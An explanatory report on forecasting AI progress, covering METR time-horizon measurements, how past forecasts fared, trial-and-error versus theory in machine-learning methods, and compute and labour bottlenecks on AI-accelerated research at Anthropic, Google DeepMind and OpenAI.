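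The blogger nostalgebraist argues that each laboratory sped up once, at different times, which could look like continuing acceleration across the industry. Suppose three laboratories each double their pace, one in 2024, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Their average pace rises from 1 to 1.33, 1.67 and 2, then stops rising because all three have already sped up. A second acceleration at the same laboratory would count against this explanation. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled after October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That estimate compares only two periods, so it can't show whether this was Anthropic's first acceleration or its second.

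### Why the measures are reaching their limits

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails, but it has few long tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers about a year of progress even at the faster doubling time. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

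METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the suite as nearly saturated. By August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding longer tasks helps only up to a point. Cotra doubts that the time horizon means much for projects lasting weeks or months. One person has to hold a one-hour debugging job in mind as a whole, but a team can split a month's work into parts. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

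METR responded in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such grades show improvement but don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on these kinds of tasks to remain hard to establish.

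### Benchmarks and everyday work

The gap is larger on work that employees hand to AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected 80% time horizons with figures from inside two companies. Horizons estimated from models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The projection for the leading model on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

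The 80% threshold makes this comparison sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign are impossible, the model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the *k* of 0.86 used above, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length. If 19% are impossible, the horizon falls about 33-fold, enough to account for the whole gap with OpenAI. Naam's projections are also estimates from another index, not METR measurements.

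His evidence on growth is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain this, because it would lower the horizon without slowing its growth. Employees may have assigned harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, the models that top the ECI fall short on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

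### The record since 2024

Pimpale and colleagues forecast in early 2025 that the best AI agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by January 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because it ignored inference compute, but it was slightly too high. They assumed that scores could reach 100%, and any faulty tasks in the benchmark would make progress level off sooner.

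They also forecast 54% for a simple agent with a few basic tools. Leaderboard scores can't test that forecast, because the software around a model affects them too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple agent and 62% with the best public agent.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described a rapid path to superintelligence. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who belong to the project, found that quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so developments it placed a year ahead were taking about 18 months. With more data in July 2026, they raised the figure to about 75%. METR's 80% horizon for coding almost exactly matched the pace of their central model but was well behind the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

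Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Many came from a panel that included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. Together with the grades from Lifland and Kokotajlo, the main results are:

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
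|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (forecasting survey) | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most of the panel) | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
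| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Most of the errors were underestimates of progress, and the largest were in mathematics. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to rise from 32% at the end of 2026 to 97% in 2030, or by about 1.1 a year in the log-odds that the ECI's formula uses. The actual rise, from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, was about four times as fast. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, partly because he thought that AI's progress in producing new insights might lag well behind its progress on hard problems with known answers.

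Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. He had often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster trend seen since 2024, and progress stayed on the faster trend. He had also read benchmark scores too literally, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny when it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

SWE-bench Verified was the main exception. Scores were already above 70% when forecasters made their predictions, and they expected the remaining gains to come faster than they did. Some also expected too much from reinforcement learning. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but models did not pass that level until early 2026.

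Forecasts did best when they extended a recent trend by a year or so, or predicted little change where institutions adapt slowly. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. A single change in the pace of progress in 2024 explains most of these misses, so they are not independent evidence that people always underestimate AI. If growth fell back to its earlier rate, forecasts based on the new rate would be too high.

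The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed direction more than once. In February 2026, when progress was behind the group's scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In November, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier. All of its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, a more demanding milestone than automating coding, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The forecasts changed mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so they depend heavily on that estimate and on the speed-up continuing to grow.

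## How trial and error can get ahead of theory

Forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's assume that developers will go on finding better training methods. Most of their current methods came from trial and error. The argument that they can continue this way without a theory has four premises:

1. Developers can cheaply measure whether a change makes a system better.
2. More compute lets them try more changes.
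3. If they keep the changes that work and build on them, their systems improve.
4. They don't need to know why a change works in order to test it or keep it.

If all four are true, developers can keep making more capable systems without understanding why training works or what the systems do internally.

The first premise matters most, because extra trials are useless to someone who can't tell a good result from a bad one. Pretraining suits the argument well, since a program can measure loss automatically and small models give results quickly. The compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough for five million experiments of 10²⁰ FLOP each. But those experiments would test changes on small models, and developers want to know how the changes will affect large ones. The effects can differ, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared LSTMs with transformers. Many things that people want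 from a system, such as good judgement, are also harder to measure than loss.

### The best of many trials

A simple model shows how far selection alone can go. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a developer tests some of them and keeps the best. On average, the winner lies this far above the mean idea:

| Ideas tested | Standard deviations above the mean | Gain from the row above |
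|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.53 |

The winner keeps improving as the number of trials grows, but each tenfold increase in trials adds less than the one before.

The average new idea is probably worse than the method it would replace. If it is two standard deviations worse, only about 2% of ideas are improvements. A laboratory that tries ten ideas then has about a 20% chance of finding an improvement, and one that tries 100 has about a 90% chance. A laboratory with little compute might therefore conclude that the field was stuck, while one with ten times as much made regular progress.

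Developers can get steadier gains by working in rounds, with each round's winner becoming the starting point for the next. Suppose instead that the mean idea is as good as the current method. Ten rounds of 100 trials then gain 25 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for a single round of 1,000. This assumes that new ideas remain as varied and as promising as the old ones, however good the system becomes.

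In this model, understanding can help by raising the average quality of the ideas people try. If an insight raises that average by one standard deviation, a developer who tests 10 ideas does as well as one who tests 100 without it. For a developer who already tests 1,000, the same insight has the same effect as running about fifty times as many trials. So the argument that experiment can do without theory also implies that theory saves more trials as the number of experiments grows.

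### Why winners look better than they are

A measured score is partly luck, since training the same model twice gives slightly different results. Picking the highest score therefore favours lucky ideas as well as good ones. These are the average results for the best of 100 ideas, with everything in units of the true spread in quality:

| Noise in each measurement | How good the winner looks | How good it is |
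|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

When the noise is as large as the real differences, the winner looks twice as good as it is. Selection still works, since the real gain is 1.8, but adding up the apparent gains overstates progress. Running the winner again gives an unbiased estimate of its quality.

Published improvements often shrink in this way, and luck is only one of the reasons. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer. Earlier papers had claimed that such alternatives reached a given loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Much of the apparent gain came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied setup for a small model, changing AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. When Wen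 and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in a run, so a developer who stops early to save compute may keep the worse one. A concurrent benchmark ranked some of the optimizers differently, apparently because it used much smaller batches of text.

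An earlier retest of changes to the transformer had a similar result. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many proposed changes, compared them under the same conditions, and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. To check their code, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. Most of the changes that did help were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team used for its tests.

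The retest may have been too harsh, because Fedus and colleagues deliberately kept the training settings fixed, and Wen's results show that even similar methods can need very different settings. Both studies still support the warning about winners that follows from the model, and they show that selection works better when someone other than the inventor repeats the test.

### Methods that worked before anyone could explain them

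Some improvements survive retesting even though nobody knows why they work. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed the part of each transformer layer that processes tokens one at a time. The standard version multiplies the token's vector *x* by a matrix of weights, replaces negative values with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. The new version computes

(*f*(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*)*W*₂

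where *W*, *V* and *W*₂ are matrices, *f* is a simple function such as "replace negatives with zero", and ⊗ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The first list acts as a gate that scales the second up or down. Shazeer made the matrices a third narrower so that the extra one added no parameters or computation.

In "GLU Variants Improve Transformer", Noam Shazeer tried seven alternatives to the standard feed-forward layer. In short training runs, the best had a loss of 1.942, compared with 1.997 for the standard version. Repeated runs typically varied by about 0.005, so picking the luckiest of seven equally good designs would produce a gain of only about 0.007. The best design kept its advantage in full-length runs, with a loss of 1.633 against 1.677. Two ungated alternatives that had beaten the standard version in the short runs finished slightly behind it in the full-length ones.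 The paper gives no explanation for the gains, attributing them to "divine benevolence".

Two of the gated designs, GEGLU and SwiGLU, also passed the retest by Fedus and colleagues, although Shazeer was one of that paper's authors. SwiGLU is now common in open language models. Developers had been benefiting from gating for years when a partial explanation appeared, six years after Shazeer's paper. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed two-layer networks, using a standard approximation for very wide networks. In this setting, the number of training steps needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to a quantity called the condition number. Gating reduces that number, so the network learns faster. The proof assumes random inputs and gives no exact result for deep language models.

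Batch normalization came with an explanation that later experiments undermined. As the parameters in a network's early layers change during training, the inputs to its later layers shift too. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, argued that this "internal covariate shift" slows learning because each layer must keep adapting to its new inputs. Their method takes the values that one unit produces for a small batch of examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. For example, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then rescales and shifts the results by amounts it learns in training. With batch normalization, one of the best image classifiers of the time reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

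Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by making the layers' inputs unstable again. They added random noise after each batch normalization layer and changed the noise's average and spread at every training step. This made the inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization, yet the noisy network trained much better than that network and almost as well as one with batch normalization and no noise. The researchers proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so that training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and a proof that holds under certain conditions.

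Developers had used batch normalization for three years with a mistaken theory of why it worked, and the mistake did not make it less effective. This strongly supports the fourth premise. But the theory had helped Ioffe and Szegedy decide what to try, as had earlier findings that networks learn faster when their inputs have an average of zero and equal spread.

Even normalization may be unnecessary. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that the normalization layers in transformers often turn inputs into outputs along an S-shaped curve. They replaced the layers with a simple S-shaped function, tanh(α*x*), and performance stayed the same or improved. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, worked out which shapes of function could replace normalization, tested many of them and kept the best. A model using it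 classified images with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for tanh and 82.3% for ordinary normalization. Gains this small could come partly from picking the best of many candidates, though the function also did better than both alternatives on image generation and DNA data.

### Rahimi, LeCun and alchemy

Ali Rahimi of Google used batch normalization as an example in a December 2017 talk that started a public argument about this way of working. He was accepting an award that he and Benjamin Recht had won at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that Rahimi said "machine learning has become alchemy". He meant that researchers had collected many tricks that worked but that they did not understand.

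Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

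LeCun also argued that insisting on theory had already done harm. Neural networks often worked, but there was no guarantee that training would converge on a good solution, so researchers largely abandoned them for over ten years in favour of methods with better mathematics. He compared this to looking under a street light for keys lost somewhere else.

Rahimi agreed with more of this than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that alchemical approaches are important because "they speed us up". He wanted people with good intuitions to share them through simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn to build models equally well. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) called for better experiments more than for mathematical theory, and said that nobody had to invent more slowly. The experiments it called for were controlled ones like a physicist's,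 which isolate a cause, whereas researchers often tried things until a benchmark score went up.

They argued that selection by score can mislead. Researchers adjust a network's design until the usual optimizer can train it. A better optimizer may then do worse on that network, because the design was tuned to the old one. In the model above, each idea is good or bad regardless of what else is in the system, so this effect can't occur. In practice, a sequence of small improvements can end at a combination that no single change improves, even when a better combination exists.

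Both sides therefore accepted trial and error but disagreed about how much effort should go into explaining the results. The noise experiment on batch normalization appeared about six months later and was the kind of work Rahimi and Recht had asked for. Another experiment in the same paper showed that several other forms of normalization worked about as well. Repeated attempts to raise a benchmark score might not have revealed this.

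LeCun's view seems to have less support in cryptography. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the exchange, likens cryptography before it had a mathematical foundation to alchemy. Designers can't tell from testing alone whether nobody can break their cipher or only they can't. Trial and error works much less well when failures stay hidden until an opponent finds them.

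### Steam, flight and fission

The steam engine fits LeCun's account only in part. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine near Birmingham in 1712, but engineers did not clearly understand its thermodynamics until around 1860, according to Ferguson's *The Origins of the Steam Engine*. By then, John Smeaton had found the best proportions for its parts through systematic tests, and James Watt had designed a much more efficient engine. The first engine produced about six horsepower, and later ones of Newcomen's design produced well over 100.

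But Newcomen's engine used another scientific discovery, that the atmosphere exerts pressure. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed a piston into the resulting vacuum. Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal had established in the 17th century that this pressure exists, and others had built devices that used it to do work. Ferguson calls this sequence of ideas an indispensable prerequisite. *Innovation and Technological Diffusion*, an economic history of early steam engines, likewise treats the invention as an exception to the belief that science contributed little to technology before the 19th century.

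Nobody knows how much of this science Newcomen had read. He spent about ten years on the engine, and one of his main improvements, spraying water inside the cylinder, may have come from an accident. The spray let the engine make 12 to 14 strokes a minute instead of three or four. According to a Swedish engineer of the time, cooling water had leaked into the cylinder and condensed the steam so fast that the piston smashed the machine. Even if the story is true, Newcomen still had to work out from the wreckage what had happened.

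Flight is a better match for Rahimi's position. In 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright built a glider that produced only a third of the lift they had calculated from published data, according to NASA's *1901 Bicycle Tests*. They began to doubt the accepted figure for air pressure on a surface, known as Smeaton's coefficient. They measured the lift of small model wings in a wind tunnel instead of building one glider after another. According to Centennial of Flight's *The Wright Story*, hundreds of these tests led to their successful glider of 1902. They flew a powered aeroplane in 1903.

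The mathematical theory of lift played little part in this. Tech for Space, an engineering website, dates Nikolai Joukowski's version of the theory's central theorem to 1906. So LeCun is right that the aeroplane came before the theory. But the Wrights used controlled experiments to find out which of their numbers were wrong, rather than simply trying things until one flew. The wind tunnel made each trial easier to run.

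Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of theory getting ahead of experiment. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. Chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission by experiment in 1938, and physicists explained it within weeks. By 1940 they were calculating how much uranium a bomb would need, years before anyone could produce that much of the right isotope. In August 1945, the United States dropped its first uranium bomb without having tested the complete design.

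The builders had to rely on theory because enriched uranium was too scarce for repeated trials. Theory could also fail badly. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test produced about two and a half times the predicted yield because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert.

These histories suggest that whether theory or invention comes first depends largely on the cost of a trial. Small training runs are like the Wrights' wind tunnel tests, while a company's largest run is more like the bomb, because the company can usually afford only one. Developers can use scaling laws to extrapolate from small runs to the largest without a theory, but these laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities or behaviour. Developers therefore have few trials to select from when an ability or behaviour appears only in the largest models.

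### The Bitter Lesson

In AI, too, researchers who relied on understanding have been overtaken. In his much-cited essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use what people know about the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. About 20 years later, search also won in Go, this time in programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned from examples replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

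Sutton sees a pattern in these cases. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. As computing gets cheaper, a method based on search or learning overtakes the hand-built one. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself.

The essay is strong evidence that more compute helps, but weaker evidence that developers can do without theory. In its examples, general methods beat methods built on knowledge of chess, Go and speech. A theory of why training works would be about learning itself, and could help developers find better general methods. Someone also had to invent the general methods, and the choice among them matters a great deal. Replacing LSTMs with transformers, for example, brought a large gain in efficiency.

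### Selection without understanding

*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment that tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it. Working in chains, people took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel's four spokes to make it roll down a track faster, and each person could see the previous person's last attempts. By the fifth person in each chain, the wheels were about 18% faster on average and close to the physical limit, but people's scores on a test of how the wheel worked had not improved.

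The evidence is mixed, however. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* cites another experiment, with the same setup, where understanding did speed up improvement. A later repeat, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, found that participants brought general technical knowledge with them, so the original result doesn't show how people would perform with no relevant understanding.

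Derex also argues that this kind of improvement has a limit. People can adjust a design only until they reach its best version, and to go further they must exploit another natural phenomenon. Early bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so makers gained speed by enlarging that wheel until the machines became dangerously unstable. The chain drive removed that limit and started a new period of small improvements. In the best-of-*n* model, this means the spread of ideas shrinks as a design matures, until someone finds a different kind of design. Selection can still find one by chance, as Derex allows, but it may take far more trials.

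Biological evolution seems to show that selection can get past such ceilings. It produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without any understanding. If evolution could do this, the argument goes, engineers who can choose what to test and what to select for should be able to do it too.

The usual objection is that repeating evolution would take too much computation. Cotra estimates that it would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 200 trillion times as much as Grok 4's training. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would not reach that level for another 20 years. The estimate also excludes the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals lived. Finally, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weak evidence of how likely that was, because no one could ask the question on a planet where it had not evolved.

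Developers don't have to repeat evolution's whole search. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and intelligence was useful only to some species, while developers can select directly for performance on intellectual tasks. Training is also much more efficient than random mutation, because developers can use calculus to work out which way to adjust every parameter. But they have no such shortcut for choosing the network's design or the training method. They have to run an experiment to find out whether a change helps, so the cost of experiments matters most in that part of the search.

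## What limits progress by experiment, and what changes when AI runs the experiments

A laboratory that improves its models by trial and error needs compute for every trial, and chips running one experiment can't run another at the same time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI spent about a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. That research budget was too small to repeat the year's training even once. If experiments a thousandth of that size were just as informative, OpenAI could have run about 333 of them on the same budget.

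The supply of chips seems to limit how many experiments researchers can run. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after finding preliminary evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

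### Small trials as a guide to large models

Small experiments save compute only if their results carry over to large models, and the gains from Wen and colleagues' best optimizers mostly didn't.

The arithmetic of picking the best of many ideas shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 ideas on models that each take a thousandth of the final model's compute, so that all the tests together cost as much as one full-size run. In the small models, the winner is on average 3.24 standard deviations better than the mean idea. Its expected advantage in the large model is 3.24 multiplied by the correlation between an idea's quality at the two sizes:

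| Correlation between small and large models | Winner's advantage in the large model | Full-size trials that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | about 125 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 2 or 3 |

Even if the results of small trials have a correlation of only 0.5 with those of full-size runs, small trials give the developer the benefit of 12 full-size runs for the compute of one. But extra trials are a poor substitute for a better correlation. At 0.5, the developer would need about five million small trials to match what 1,000 achieve at 0.8.

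### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept hiring more of them.

Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics to describe the same effect in AI research:

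improvement per year = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

*A* is the efficiency of current methods, *F* is total research effort, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping-on-toes".

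If efficiency triples every year, φ is 0 and λ is 1, research effort must also triple every year to sustain that pace. If φ is 0.5 instead, effort needs to grow only 1.7-fold a year. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41%. Whitfill and Wu had not yet estimated either exponent for the leading AI companies, so this limit exists in principle, but its strength is unknown.

### Goals without an automatic score

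Selection improves whatever the developer measures, which may not be what the developer wants. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the code changes by AI agents that they reviewed, even though all the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified.

AI agents are also much better at tasks that are easy to check. In March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated a time horizon of between a month and several years for such software tasks, far above METR's estimate of about 12 hours for its general suite. Redwood's estimate is a tentative judgement based partly on a few demonstrations, and its estimate for 90% reliability is much lower. Automating research with such agents should therefore speed up work on training code and loss much more than work on judgement or safety.

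### Trading labour for compute

If AI systems greatly increase the amount of research labour but the supply of chips stays the same, the effect on progress depends on how well labour can replace compute. A careful researcher can learn more from each experiment or avoid pointless ones. But some ideas may need a large experiment no matter how carefully researchers think about them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute *K* and labour *L* as

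*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on research effort. The table holds compute fixed and gives both inputs equal weight, with research effort starting at 1:

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling | Labour needed to triple effort |
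|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None | 5.8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None | 9 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 | 26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | Impossible |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Impossible |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down buys more of whatever becomes relatively cheap, and σ measures how strongly the company responds. If σ is 2, for example, halving the price of compute leads the company to use four times as much compute per researcher.

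Their first estimate was 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute. Their second was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates differ because the first measures compute in operations and the second in experiments close to the size of the leading models. The price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies responded by spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as they would if compute and labor were good substitutes. But if the price of an operation halves while the leading models use ten times as much compute, an experiment close to their size costs five times as much. Measured in such experiments, compute became more expensive relative to wages, so the growing share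 spent on it suggests that labor is a poor substitute.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute throughout. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

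The conditions for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods at an ever-increasing rate without new chips, depend on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, an explosion happens when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, it happens only when φ alone is greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a fixed number of human researchers would already be making ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

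The work left to people can also limit progress, even when AI does most of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of human labour among the possible bottlenecks, alongside compute for experiments, training and running the models. If AI did 80% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only five times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

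### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

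METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

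Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. He also notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the result is unlikely to reflect what they hoped to find.

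METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. The reasoning behind the 80% estimate is harder to assess because Anthropic redacted it.

Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk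 Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

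In an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. His remark and the October report could both be true. Google released more models between the two, and AI could also be contributing a lot without raising the overall pace, if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI is making up for that. But the October report is better evidence about the overall pace than an executive's remark, because it addressed the pace directly.

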